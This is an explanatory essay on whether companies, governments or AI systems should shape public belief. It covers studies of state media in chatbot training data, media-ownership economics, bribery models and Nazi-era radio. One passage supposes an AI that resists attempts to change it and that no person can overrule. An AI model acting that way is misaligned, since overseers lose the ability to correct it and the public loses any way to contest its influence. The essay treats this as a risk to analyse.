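# Who should control public thought in a world of advanced AI: companies, governments or machines

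## What controlling public thought means and how to compare controllers

Control of public thought is one actor's ability to change what a large part of a population believes, by choosing what people see, hear or get as an answer, in a way that others cannot readily offset. Governments have sought it through censorship and state broadcasting, and newspaper and television owners have sought it through what they publish. Social media companies gained a version of it in the 2010s, as software took over choosing which posts their users see. Chatbots are the newest channel, and they write a fresh answer for each person who asks. They run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that companies train on vast amounts of text to produce text. Companies own chatbots and governments regulate them, but chatbots also tell people some things that neither chose.

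The text used to train an LLM can change its answer to a political question. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked "Is China an autocracy?" of several versions of Llama 2, an LLM that Meta had released in a form researchers could modify. The versions differed in the extra Chinese-language text the team had trained them on. The original model answered yes, and so did a version trained on a random sample of Chinese web text. A version trained on extra articles from state-controlled media called China a hybrid. The version trained on articles the Chinese government had scripted rejected the term "autocracy" and cited the country's "people's democracy".

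When someone puts the same question to a commercial chatbot, more parties may have shaped the answer. The company that owns the chatbot may have told it not to take sides on systems of government, or to avoid words that would offend a customer. A government may have required that instruction by law or asked for it in private. The government may also have shaped the answer without contacting the company, by filling the web with its own articles, which the model then learned from. Waight and colleagues argue that public debate has concentrated on owners and regulators and overlooked this last route. The model may also lean one way without anyone in the company or any government intending it. The user sees the same few confident sentences whichever of these influences shaped the answer.

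### Where an owner can intervene

A chatbot's owner can influence what it says at several stages of building and running it. In pretraining, developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The owner chooses that text. In post-training, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the highly rated ones. The owner writes the rating rules, including any for political questions. Once the model is in use, an operator gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompany every conversation and that users normally do not see. The owner can also decide which websites the chatbot searches before it answers, and can filter its answers.

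*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes which of these instructions take priority. The company that built the model sets rules that nobody further down can override, a business that builds a product on the model adds its own, and the user's wishes come last. Most providers keep their system prompts secret and can rewrite them at short notice, so an owner who wanted to change the model's answer about China by tomorrow would start with the system prompt. But the model might not comply. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers, found contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve, and warn that regulators who rely on them may get a "false sense of control".

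A government can act at any of these steps by giving the owner orders. It can also influence the pretraining text without the owner's cooperation, most easily in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up 17.8 percent of Uyghur web text.

### Control, persuasion and education

Canvassers and newspaper columnists try to persuade people, and their opponents can try to persuade the same people. Persuasion becomes control when the persuader also decides whether opponents get a hearing. Education goes deeper than most persuasion because it reaches children who know little of the alternatives. But schools ordinarily work in the open, parents and later reading can offset what they teach, and good teachers give pupils the means to check what they are told. A single authority that ran every school would be closer to control. John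 Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, opposed a general state education because he thought it would mould people to be alike. Influence is the broadest of these terms, since a neighbour or a mistaken encyclopedia entry can influence what people believe without controlling it.

Control in this sense does not require lying. An editor who prints only true stories, but picks them all from one side, can greatly change what readers believe if they have no other source of news.

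Controlling public thought requires changing what people believe. Badouard (2026) recounts in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* that sociologists since Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s have kept finding limits to the media's influence on opinion. People take their views largely from friends, family and colleagues, and the media work indirectly, through the better-informed members of those circles. A government could own every radio station in a country and still fail to convince the listeners. Badouard allows that chatbots may be different, since they sound human and can keep up a personal exchange for months. But owning a channel shows only that the owner had an opportunity to influence people, and showing that the owner changed anyone's beliefs requires separate evidence.

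### Companies, governments and machines

Corporate control is control by the owners or managers of a private firm, whether they want profit or a political result. State control is control by a government, through ownership, censorship, licensing, laws or pressure. Both kinds of control often exist in the same medium. Capture occurs when a government or other interest gains control of a medium it does not formally own. For example, if a ministry controls what a newspaper prints by threatening its licence, the newspaper is under state control regardless of who owns it. Control is concentrated when it belongs to one actor or a few acting together.

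Automated control is harder to classify. In this form of control, a machine selects information or makes arguments, and either no person chose the effect on belief in detail or no person can overrule the machine. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It bases this on how the systems function and leaves open whether they are conscious. It argues only that they now shape information and outcomes in ways that no single person fully predicts or answers for. Calling a system an actor risks excusing its owners, even though somebody pays for the servers and somebody could usually retrain the system or turn it off. How much control the machine itself has varies between systems.

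A ranking system is the software that orders the posts in a social media feed. Engineers give it a target, such as clicks, and it learns which posts raise clicks. If angry posts do, the system shows more of them, though nobody at the company asked for that. The company still sets the target and can change it.

A chatbot's leanings do not come from a single setting that someone could change. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT, Claude and Gemini models in 112 languages how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine. The answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. On a scale from −100 (wholly on Ukraine's side) to 100 (wholly on Russia's), the average was about −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Probably no one at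 the three rival companies chose this pattern. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training text may explain it, but did not trace the pattern to that text.

Other leanings are more closely tied to the model's maker. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compares how LLMs from different parts of the world describe political figures, and finds that their moral judgements vary with both the model's home region and the language of the question. A given slant may be deliberate, accidental, or an accident that the company noticed and left in place. In the last case, the distinction between automated and corporate control becomes less clear.

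An AI that no person can overrule would differ from both a feed and a present-day chatbot. It might gain that position because a law gave it the last word, because it resisted attempts to change it, or because people relied on it so heavily that nobody kept the knowledge to contradict it. No country has yet put an AI in that position over its public information, though some people would welcome one because they hope a machine would be more impartial than any owner or minister.

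### Mill, Pettit and Lippmann

Whether any of these controllers is dangerous depends on what is wrong with controlling thought. In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that anyone who silences an opinion assumes infallibility. By this he means deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not merely feeling sure of the answer. If the silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct an error. If it is false, they no longer have to defend the truth and come to hold it as a "dead dogma". Most often, Mill thought, rival opinions each hold part of the truth, and only a contest between them brings out the rest. He wrote that even the best government has no more title to this power than the worst.

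One objection to Mill is that governments have to act on beliefs they can't be certain of, and nobody calls this a claim to infallibility. Mill answered that relying on an opinion because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from shielding it from refutation. A harder problem in applying Mill today is that feeds and chatbots seldom silence anyone. A chatbot may leave a dissenting article out of its answer, but the article stays online. Newspaper editors have always left things out too, because a front page can't hold everything. Mill's argument therefore counts against selection only where people have no practical way around it.

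In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit describes freedom as non-domination. One agent dominates another when it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to take account of the other's interests and ideas, even if it never uses that capacity. His standard example is the slave of a kind master, who may go for years without an order or a blow but is still unfree, because everything depends on the master staying kind. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, including the deceptive shaping of people's beliefs, so his account extends fairly easily to companies that run AI systems. On this account, a company that could slant a billion answers unchecked dominates its users even in a year when it slants none.

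Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older idea of freedom as the absence of interference, object that freedom depends on how probable interference is. If the master will never interfere, they see little loss of freedom. On that view, one could compare controllers by character and track record. This seems reasonable when a controller's conduct is predictable, but companies change owners, governments change hands, and a new version of a model may behave differently from the last.

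Pettit holds that only an agent, whether a person or a group, can dominate others, and that a mere system cannot. A ranking algorithm therefore dominates nobody, though the people who can change its target may dominate a great many. An AI that pursued its own ends, and that no person could overrule, might well count as an agent. If it did, it would dominate people even if its intentions were good, just as a well-meaning master does.

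Walter Lippmann, the American journalist, was less hopeful about the public. In *Public Opinion* (1922) he argued that people act on pictures in their heads of a world too large and complicated for them to know at first hand. One reason is lack of time, and he cited surveys in which readers spent about 15 minutes a day on the newspaper. He thought the press could not make up for this, because news signals that something has happened but rarely includes the facts behind it. In his view, somebody has to organise information before it reaches the people who act on it, and he wanted permanent bureaus of experts to do this. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he went further and dismissed the citizen who is competent to judge every issue as a false ideal.

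A chatbot that sums up a tax bill in four sentences meets the need that Lippmann described, and probably meets it better than his bureaus would have. But Lippmann insisted that the experts who gathered facts should not also make the decisions, and he expected them to report mainly to officials. The philosopher John Dewey, in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), still thought Lippmann trusted experts too much. Dewey wrote that experts who lose touch with the public become a class with its own interests, and that the person who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches. Lippmann's point about time and expertise still holds, so someone has to organise public information. It doesn't follow that there should be only one organiser, and who should do the organising remains an open question, with economists having made a case for public owners and a case for private ones.

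### Five tests

These arguments lead to five tests for comparing a company, a government and a machine. A truthful controller is better than a lying one, but truthfulness is not one of the tests because somebody would have to judge what is true, and who gets to appoint that judge is a large part of the dispute.

Accountability, a criterion taken from Pettit, is whether the people affected can learn what the controller did and make it answer for that. Power stops being arbitrary when the people under it can contest its use and win without relying on the controller's goodwill. Voters can dismiss a government, at least where elections are free. Customers can leave a company, but this helps only if they find out what it did and have somewhere else to go. A machine has no office or income to lose, so it can be held to account only through a person who is responsible for it.

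The test of pluralism, Mill's remedy for fallible authorities, is whether people have and use several independent sources that can contradict one another. Mill wrote that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, not only from teachers who state them in order to refute them. A chatbot that lists the views on both sides is still one source, and several chatbots may amount to fewer independent sources than they seem to. The three models in Chupilkin's test came from rival companies, but they gave more Russia-leaning answers in largely the same countries' languages, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.76. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could get worse as people and AI systems learn from each other's output and the range of ideas available to both narrows.

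Mill and Pettit both assume that people can see the power they are up against. Detectability is how easily outsiders can notice that someone or something is steering belief, and without it nobody will contest or correct the steering. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page, so a critic can compare two papers, but chatbot answers vary from one user to the next. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with different political profiles. ChatGPT's suggestions mostly overlapped, but its reasons and wording shifted to suit the profile, and its choice of news items varied a good deal. The news items varied even within a single account, so a critic comparing two different answers cannot easily tell whether the difference comes from a slant or from chance.

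Finding out who put a slant in a model is harder still. Models from different countries differ in training data, design and their developers' choices as well as in their regulators, so comparing them cannot show that regulation caused a refusal, as *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out. The study instead kept the request the same and changed only the political target. This method can show that a model treats two governments differently, but not who made it do so.

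Reversibility is whether people can replace the controller and undo its effects on belief. Mill trusted human judgement only because human errors can be corrected, and that reason does not apply to a controller that nobody can correct. Reversibility depends as much on the means of control as on who the controller is. An owner can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but the effects of training last longer. Waight and colleagues cite evidence that developers cannot easily remove the influence of particular texts without damaging the model. People's beliefs may persist even after the prompt or the model has been changed.

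Reach is how many people a controller affects, and how strongly. It follows from the definition of control, since an actor few people heed controls little, however badly it does on the other tests. Reach isn't bad in itself, and Lippmann's organisers would have been useless without it, but the more reach a controller has, the more harm it does when it fails another test.

Few people use chatbots for news, but the share is growing. The Reuters Institute's yearly report on news habits (2026) used a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 percent used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and 1 percent called AI their main source. In the 27 markets where the survey asked how often people click through to the original source, 9 percent of respondents used chatbots for news and 4 percent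 said they always or often click through, or roughly four in nine chatbot news users. In the United States, 15 percent of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes and 65 percent never do, while 59 percent get news from social media at least sometimes, according to Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026). About half of American adults used chatbots for something in mid-October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, but Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that only 8 percent used them for information about the vote.

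These figures probably understate the reach of AI answers, because they include only people who think of themselves as following the news or an election. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a survey in which 9 percent had used AI for news in the past week, but 38 percent had used it to get information of some kind and 57 percent had seen AI-written answers in a search engine. Someone who asks a chatbot whether China is an autocracy would probably not call that news, so only the larger figures would include them. Among those who used AI for factual questions, 75 percent trusted the answers.

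## State and private ownership of the news in 97 countries

*Who Owns the Media?* (2003) is the broadest test of the economists' arguments for public and private owners, though it predates social media. Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues traced who owned the leading newspapers and television stations in 97 countries at the end of 1999. State ownership was highest in autocracies, and countries with more of it tended to have fewer political rights and lower life expectancy. For television, the researchers put the BBC in the same category as a channel run by Myanmar's army, and the results were less clear than for newspapers.

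### The public interest and public choice theories

The public interest theory holds that a well-meaning government should supply the news because markets do it badly. Economists call news a public good because it is hard to keep from people who have not paid for it, so private firms may produce too little. Gathering news is expensive, but passing it to one more person costs almost nothing, which favours a single large supplier. Private outlets may also serve a ruling class, and poorly informed readers have no way to tell. The BBC's early managers used these arguments to defend its publicly funded monopoly of British broadcasting.

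According to public choice theory, politicians who own the news use it to stay in office by hiding their failures, so voters can no longer judge them. Private owners are also biased, but when several compete, voters have a chance to compare accounts.

If the first theory is right, governments that answer to their people should own more of the media, and state ownership should go with a freer press and better health. If the second is right, autocrats should own more, and their countries should do worse on both.

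The British economist Ronald Coase (1974), in *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas*, had complained that his colleagues never applied the first theory consistently. They wanted governments to regulate food and other goods because consumers know too little to choose well, yet they trusted the same consumers to choose among ideas without help. Coase found it hard to believe that people judge rival economic policies better than rival foods. He blamed the self-interest and self-esteem of intellectuals, who make their living in the market for ideas and would rather see other people regulated.

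Coase criticized British newspapers for praising press freedom while supporting the BBC's monopoly, which spared them from competing with commercial stations for advertising. The newspapers also won restrictions on the BBC's news, including a ban on broadcasting any before 7 p.m. Coase wanted economists to make the same assumption about how competent and honest governments are in the markets for goods and ideas. By the usual tests of market failure, he argued, the case for intervention is stronger for ideas than for most goods, though he did not conclude that the state should run the press. Djankov and colleagues took this argument as a reason to study the media, because if state ownership brings benefits anywhere, they should appear there.

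### Tracing the owners

In each country the researchers took the five largest daily newspapers by circulation and the five largest television stations by viewing, as long as they carried local news. They also recorded who owned the top radio station. To find an outlet's real owner, they identified the largest holder with at least 20 percent of the voting rights, then the largest holder behind that one, until they reached a family, a government or some other final owner. For example, SBS controlled the Norwegian station TVN. A Dutch firm was the largest holder in SBS, another company controlled the Dutch firm, and the Schneider family controlled that company, so the researchers counted the Schneiders as TVN's owners.

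This method identifies owners but misses government control over privately owned media. One company published all five of Singapore's largest dailies, and the researchers recorded it as private because a family controlled about 47 percent of its votes. But the government had to approve the holders of special shares that carried 200 votes each. The researchers did not count Malaysian newspapers as state-owned either, although the papers had to renew their licences every year and editors who ran critical views came under pressure to resign. The researchers accept that their figures understate the state's influence. Counting such papers as private probably also makes private ownership look worse than it otherwise would.

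In 1999, the state owned on average 29 percent of a country's leading newspapers, 60 percent of its leading television stations and 72 percent of its top radio stations. Families owned 57 percent of the newspapers and 34 percent of the television stations, so the practical alternative to government ownership was usually a rich family. Only 4 percent of media firms had widely spread shareholders, which is very low even for large companies. Djankov and colleagues suggest that a newspaper brings its owner fame and political influence, so somebody will usually pay to control it. Their data don't measure how many votes such an owner could move, but other researchers have measured this directly.

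State ownership differed greatly by region. By share of audience, African governments held 61 percent of the newspaper market and 84 percent of the television market. Western European governments owned none of the leading newspapers but held 55 percent of television. In the United States the government owned none of the leading outlets in either medium.

### Freedom and health under state ownership

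The researchers first compared countries to see which governments owned the most media, holding income, primary schooling and the state's role in the wider economy constant. The expected state share of the newspaper market was 67 percentage points lower in the least autocratic country on their scale than in the most autocratic, and the share of television was 58 points lower. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that states own media to serve the public.

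They then also held autocracy constant and looked at how countries fared. The table gives the expected difference between a country where the state owns all the leading outlets and one where it owns none.

| Outcome | Newspapers | Television |
|---|---|---|
| Political rights (0 to 1) | −0.18 | −0.12* |
| Civil liberties (0 to 1) | −0.15 | −0.07* |
| Security of property (0 to 1) | −0.27 | −0.02* |
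| Journalists in jail, 1997–99 (0 to 1, higher is worse) | +0.45 | +0.41 |
| Internet access free of a state monopoly (0 or 1) | −0.42 | −0.13* |
| Life expectancy | −9.8 years | −9.6 years |

*\* Not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.*

The differences are all in the same direction, and most of the newspaper results hold without the rich OECD countries. A second count of jailed journalists, from Reporters sans Frontières, showed no significant result. Jailings are an awkward measure because a state that fully controls its media has few critical journalists to arrest.

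The life expectancy figure is too large to take at face value, because selling the state's newspapers is unlikely to add ten years to the average life. Governments that own newspapers probably also do other things that shorten lives. A free press can still save lives. The economist Amartya Sen argued that its absence contributed to almost 30 million deaths in China's famine of 1958 to 1961, while independent India, with its critical newspapers, has avoided famine on that scale.

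The data describe 97 countries at one moment, so they cannot show what happened after a government bought or sold a newspaper. Djankov and colleagues concede that some unmeasured factor may explain both the ownership and the outcomes. They reply that any such factor must reflect the state's interest in controlling information, which would still support the public choice theory. This reply is too quick. *The Political Economy of Mass Media* (Prat and Strömberg, 2011) points out that cause may run the other way, since politicians with more chances to be corrupt have more reason to silence the press. It adds that countries that do one thing right tend to do many things right, and no list of controls is likely to capture them all.

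The study also cannot compare a state that owns all the news with a company that owns all of it, because the only private media monopoly it contains is Singapore's. The researchers tried to separate the effect of state ownership from that of monopoly by grouping countries according to the state's share of the press. The evidence was very weak, though it did not suggest that monopoly alone was to blame. They mostly compared state ownership with markets that had several private owners, and a market with one dominant private owner might do much worse.

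### The BBC and independence from ministers

Djankov and colleagues counted the BBC as state-owned because the public paid for it through a compulsory licence fee and the prime minister in practice chose its governors. Its charter contained safeguards against government interference. In Myanmar, the information ministry ran the largest station and the army the second largest, with full power over content and staff. Counting both countries' broadcasters as state-owned produces some odd rankings, with the state holding a larger share of television in Denmark (80 percent) than in Uzbekistan (73 percent), and a larger share in Britain (60 percent) than in Azerbaijan (31 percent).

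This mixture may be one reason why the television results are weaker. The newspaper figures are less mixed because no government in Western Europe or the Americas owned a leading daily. Djankov and colleagues prefer a different but compatible explanation, that private newspapers keep a check on state television, and they found worse outcomes where the state owned both.

Djankov and colleagues describe a Ukrainian presidential election that helps to separate the effects of ownership from those of political ties. Monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe measured how much of each channel's election coverage went to the incumbent and how much of that coverage was favourable.

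| Channel | Owner | Coverage given to the incumbent | Favourable part of that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT1 | The state | 51% | 75% |
| Inter | Private, with a deputy speaker of parliament holding a third | 48.5% | 73% |
| 1+1 | Private and foreign majority, with a non-voting state stake | 34% | 50% |
| STB | Private | 23% | 40% |

Inter was legally private, but its coverage was almost the same as the state channel's. The comparison covers only four channels in one election, but it suggests that an outlet's links to politicians can matter as much as who formally owns it.

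Benesch (2010), in *Governance of Public Broadcasters and Television Consumption*, combined Djankov and colleagues' ownership figures for 21 European countries with a survey in which more than 40,000 people reported how long they spent on television, radio and newspapers. People watched less television, including less news, where the state owned more of it. The difference was largest where a ministry supervised the public broadcaster and smaller where a separate regulator did. Where public broadcasters regulated themselves, more state ownership went with more viewing.

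Benesch also checked whether public funding caused the problem, since it might make broadcasters lazy. Broadcasters that earned more from advertising lost fewer viewers overall, but they did no better with news. She interprets this to mean that public funding makes entertainment duller, while political influence makes news worse. Viewing time is a rough measure of quality, since people also watch slanted news they enjoy. Only five of the countries let broadcasters regulate themselves, and those countries may differ in other ways.

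Knowledge is a better measure of what a broadcaster does for its audience. *Auntie knows best?* (Soroka, Andrews and colleagues, 2013) compared people who watched public news with people who watched commercial news in several countries. The researchers matched viewers who were similarly likely to watch public news, to avoid crediting broadcasters with knowledge their viewers already had. Overall, public news increased viewers' knowledge of current affairs, but some broadcasters increased it much more than others, and the gain varied with the broadcaster's legal independence, share of public funding and audience share.

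Neff and Pickard (2021), in *Funding Democracy*, compared public media in 33 countries and found that secure multi-year funding and legal protection from ministers were correlated with healthier democracies. Differences in the samples may explain the apparent contradiction with Djankov and colleagues. Neff and Pickard chose only countries that a democracy index rated as full or flawed democracies, partly to exclude broadcasters that serve as government mouthpieces. Their results are therefore little evidence of what an autocrat would do with a television station. Their findings, too, are correlations, and could not show whether protected broadcasters came before healthy democracies or after them.

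These studies suggest that a news outlet's independence from ministers matters more than who owns it. *Public Media Autonomy and Accountability*, a study of 12 democracies by Benson, Powers and Neff, lists rules that protect this independence, including multi-year funding and charters that limit partisan influence. The same rules would also be relevant to state-funded AI models.

A state that grants its public media independence can usually withdraw it. In Pettit's terms, it keeps the capacity to interfere even while it holds back. The Nazis took control of Germany's state radio in 1933 without having to buy out private stations. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom, warns that the capture of public media comes before a wider loss of freedom.

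In a democracy, funding is the easiest means of influencing public media. Federal support for American public media was only about $1.60 per person a year before it ended in 2025, according to Pressing Issues' *Public Media Isn’t Optional for Democracy*, and rural stations depended on it most. In Britain, a serious editorial error in the BBC programme *Panorama* led to political attacks on the broadcaster in November 2025. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) argued that such errors give hostile critics cover to attack public broadcasting itself, and that the controversy can weaken a government's commitment to funding it. Public broadcasters can also be influenced through their boards. RMIT's *BBC turmoil a chance to reflect on social value and democratic role* (2025) includes the charge that the board of the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, broke internal and legal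 standards by interfering in the case of the presenter Antoinette Lattouf.

### How a government buys silence

Private owners can be bribed too. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models when a government will bribe them. In the model, a politician in office faces an election. The politician is either good or bad, and voters cannot tell which without help. If the politician is bad, the news outlets may all obtain the same proof of it. The model then has three steps.

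1. The politician privately offers each outlet a reward for holding back the proof. The reward may be cash, or a law that helps the owner's other businesses.
2. Each outlet compares the reward with what it would earn by publishing. Outlets that publish the story share a fixed amount of audience money between them.
3. Voters re-elect the politician unless at least one outlet publishes, because one report is enough to inform everybody.

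Since a single report would expose the story, the politician has to pay every outlet to keep quiet or pay none. If all but one agreed, the last could publish alone and earn all the audience revenue, so it would refuse a smaller payment. Every outlet is in that position, so the politician must pay each one as if it were the only outlet with the story.

Let *n* be the number of outlets, *a* the total audience revenue, and *r* the value of re-election to the politician. Let *τ* be the politician's cost of delivering one dollar of benefit to an outlet. Silencing one outlet costs *τa*, and silencing them all costs *nτa*. The politician pays if *nτa* is less than *r*.

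Suppose a story is worth $10 million in audience revenue to an outlet that publishes it alone, and re-election is worth $100 million to a politician. Each dollar of benefit to an outlet costs the politician two dollars, because secret favours are risky and hard to arrange, so silencing each outlet costs $20 million. The politician would pay $60 million to silence three outlets, but silencing six would cost $120 million, more than the office is worth, so the story would come out. Bribing each of the six with about $1.7 million, what each would earn if all published, would fail because any one of them could earn the full $10 million by publishing alone.

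Ownership affects *τ*, the government's cost of giving an outlet a dollar of benefit. That cost is low when a minister appoints a station's managers. If it is only 50 cents, silencing six outlets costs $30 million, and it would take more than 20 outlets to make silencing them all too expensive. Besley and Prat expect state media to be the cheapest to capture, except for broadcasters such as the BBC, whose governance keeps ministers at a distance. By this reasoning, a well-protected public broadcaster may be harder to capture than a private newspaper whose owner also builds roads for the government.

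The best direct evidence comes from Peru, where Vladimiro Montesinos, President Alberto Fujimori's security chief, kept records of the bribes he paid in the 1990s. As Prat and Strömberg recount from research by John McMillan and Pablo Zoido, he spent less than $300,000 a month on politicians and about $250,000 on judges, but more than $3 million on television channels. He needed only a majority in Congress, so he could replace a greedy legislator with a cheaper one, but he needed every important channel. Channel N, a small cable station, refused his money and later broadcast a video of him bribing a politician, which brought the government down.

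Evidence from other countries fits the model less closely. Besley and Prat found that leaders had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state held at least 30 percent of the newspaper market, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Where the top five papers had more than three-quarters of the market, whoever owned them, the average was 10.8 years against 5.3. These are comparisons of averages, and Besley and Prat do not claim that ownership caused the difference. In Argentina, Rafael Di Tella and Ignacio Franceschelli found that private newspapers gave corruption scandals less front-page space when they received more government advertising, which is closer to the bargain in the model.

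More outlets help only if they are independent, since one deal can silence ten titles that share an owner. In Besley and Prat's model, higher startup costs lead to fewer outlets and easier capture. This suggests that chatbots may be easy to capture, because a leading AI model is very expensive to train. A chatbot also answers one person at a time. One honest chatbot among six would inform its own users, but its answers might never reach the other five companies' users the way Channel N's video reached Peru.

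The model covers hidden facts but not slant. Besley and Prat cite research in which bias comes from readers who want their views confirmed or from reporters with strong opinions, and more competition can make that bias worse. Their result also assumes that the politician has to pay for silence. Prat and Strömberg note that a government able to prosecute or kill journalists can offer them their freedom or their lives at no cost to itself. *τ* is then close to zero, and no number of outlets makes silence too expensive.

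## German radio under two governments, 1929 to 1938

For more than three years before January 1933, Germany's Weimar Republic, the democracy founded in 1919, used radio to defend itself and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Adolf Hitler then became chancellor and gained control of the stations, which had the same transmitters and largely the same listeners as before. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, estimate that radio reduced the Nazi vote before Hitler took control and increased it afterwards.

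### How the state came to run the stations

The state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasting companies in 1923 and 1924, and at first each company chose its own programmes. Politicians soon worried about radio's influence on a mass audience. The state took a majority stake in Dradag, the agency that produced the political news, and required its editors to follow official positions. A 1926 regulation banned political content altogether. During the 1928 election campaign, stations broadcast concerts, lectures, sport and weather but nothing about the parties.

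The ban lasted until 1929, when the government used the radio to campaign against a referendum that the Nazis and other right-wing parties had organised against the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. Political broadcasts became more frequent after that. In the 1930 parliamentary campaign every major party got airtime except the Nazis and the Communists. In the 1932 presidential election only the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, could speak on the radio, which excluded Hitler, his main opponent. Chancellor Franz von Papen, who was courting the Nazis that summer, let them on three times before the July parliamentary election, while government speakers appeared 16 times. Before the November election government speakers appeared 17 times and the Nazis did not appear at all.

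In the second half of 1932, Papen's government also centralised radio by putting the regional companies under the Ministry of the Interior, and the minister ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour" in which ministers could defend their policies.

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. He had never spoken on the radio before. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March, he spoke on it 16 times. Nazi officials as a whole appeared 28 times in those weeks, compared with four times in the previous ten years. The Nazis gave their coalition partner, the German National People's Party, 12 appearances and shut out everyone else. They later dismissed staff they considered unreliable, but did not fully control the stations until the autumn.

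### Estimating the effect on votes

Adena and colleagues looked at where people could receive a radio signal rather than at who owned a radio. Owners tended to be richer and to live in cities, so comparing them with non-owners would be misleading, and even in 1934 only a third of households had a set. The researchers calculated the signal strength in 958 districts from the location, frequency and power of each transmitter, using an engineering model that allows for the terrain. They then followed the Nazi vote in those districts through the five parliamentary elections from 1928 to 1933, which removes the influence of anything about a district that stayed the same, such as its religion. For 1931 to 1933 they could also use the number of radio subscriptions.

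The researchers found that good reception held the Nazis back from 1929 and helped them in March 1933, as would be expected if the changing content of the broadcasts influenced voters. Radio also reduced support for the 1929 referendum and raised Hindenburg's vote in 1932. It had no effect on outcomes measured before the stations carried political news, which suggests that places with good reception were not simply different from the start.

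In September 1930 the Nazis won 18.2 percent of the vote. The researchers estimate that without radio they would have won 22.3 percent, close to the 24.5 percent won by the Social Democrats, the largest party. In March 1933 the Nazis won 43.9 percent, compared with an estimated 41.0 percent without radio. That 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of what they gained between November 1932 and March 1933. It is large for five weeks of broadcasting, especially since the campaign was aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. Some of it may have come from the end of the hostile broadcasts, which had been holding the Nazi vote down in the same places.

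Neither difference changed who governed Germany. Hitler was already chancellor in March 1933, and with 41 percent of the vote his party would still have been by far the largest. Adena and colleagues argue that the 1930 difference could have mattered more, because if the Nazis had been almost level with the Social Democrats, they would have had a stronger claim to choose the chancellor two years earlier than they did. That is plausible but impossible to check. A shift of three or four points carried more risk in Germany than in a stable democracy, where it changes which party leads the next government. Several German parties wanted to abolish democracy, and no democratic coalition had a majority after 1930.

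### Terror in the March 1933 campaign

Nazi support was on average stronger in the countryside (Selb and Munzert, 2018, *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*), where radio reception was worse. If the Nazi vote grew fastest in rural areas in 1930 for reasons unrelated to broadcasting, poor reception could look like the cause. But that would predict the same pattern in March 1933, when it in fact reversed. Any rival explanation therefore has to account for the reversal in early 1933, when the political direction of the broadcasts also changed.

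In *Coercion and Consent in Nazi Germany* (2007), the historian Richard Evans argues against colleagues who think the dictatorship rested mainly on consent. Nazis shot the Social Democratic mayor of Stassfurt on 5 February 1933. On 22 February the party's paramilitary stormtroopers severely beat Adam Stegerwald, a former minister from the Catholic Centre Party, at an election meeting. The Reichstag Fire Decree of 28 February suspended freedom of the press and of assembly and let the police hold people indefinitely without a court order. During 1933 the authorities detained perhaps 100,000 people without trial, most of them Communists or Social Democrats.

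Violence could distort a comparison between places with good and bad reception if it was more severe in one group than in the other. The workers' parties were strongest in industrial areas, and the big cities had the best reception. If fear kept left-wing voters at home there, the Nazi share of the vote would have risen in places with radio whatever the stations broadcast. The arrests and the broadcasts began within weeks of each other, so their timing cannot be used to separate their effects. The estimate for March 1933 is therefore less secure than the one for 1930, when the Nazis did not control the police.

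The result for party membership has a similar weakness. Adena and colleagues found that radio had no effect on membership until the Nazis controlled it, and then helped them to enrol new members in 1933. But Evans describes how members of Catholic, liberal and conservative parties came under pressure that spring to join the Nazis or lose their state jobs, which included teaching, policing and work for the post office and public transport. If state employees were concentrated in towns with good reception, some of the apparent effect of radio came from fear of dismissal.

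Historians also disagree about how well Nazi propaganda worked before 1933. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, said in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. This cannot be true of Hitler's appointment, because radio had worked against him for years beforehand. Selb and Munzert quote the historian Ian Kershaw's remark that studies of Nazi propaganda have generally assumed that it succeeded. They tested this assumption for Hitler's public speeches, the party's main campaign tool while it was off the air. Between March 1927 and March 1933 he made 455 appearances before a total of at least 4.5 million people. They compared changes in the vote between areas he visited and similar areas he did not. Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of the eligible electorate, and few were statistically distinguishable from zero.

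The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew to 21 events around the country. Hitler's visits did win him votes, though far too few to beat Hindenburg.

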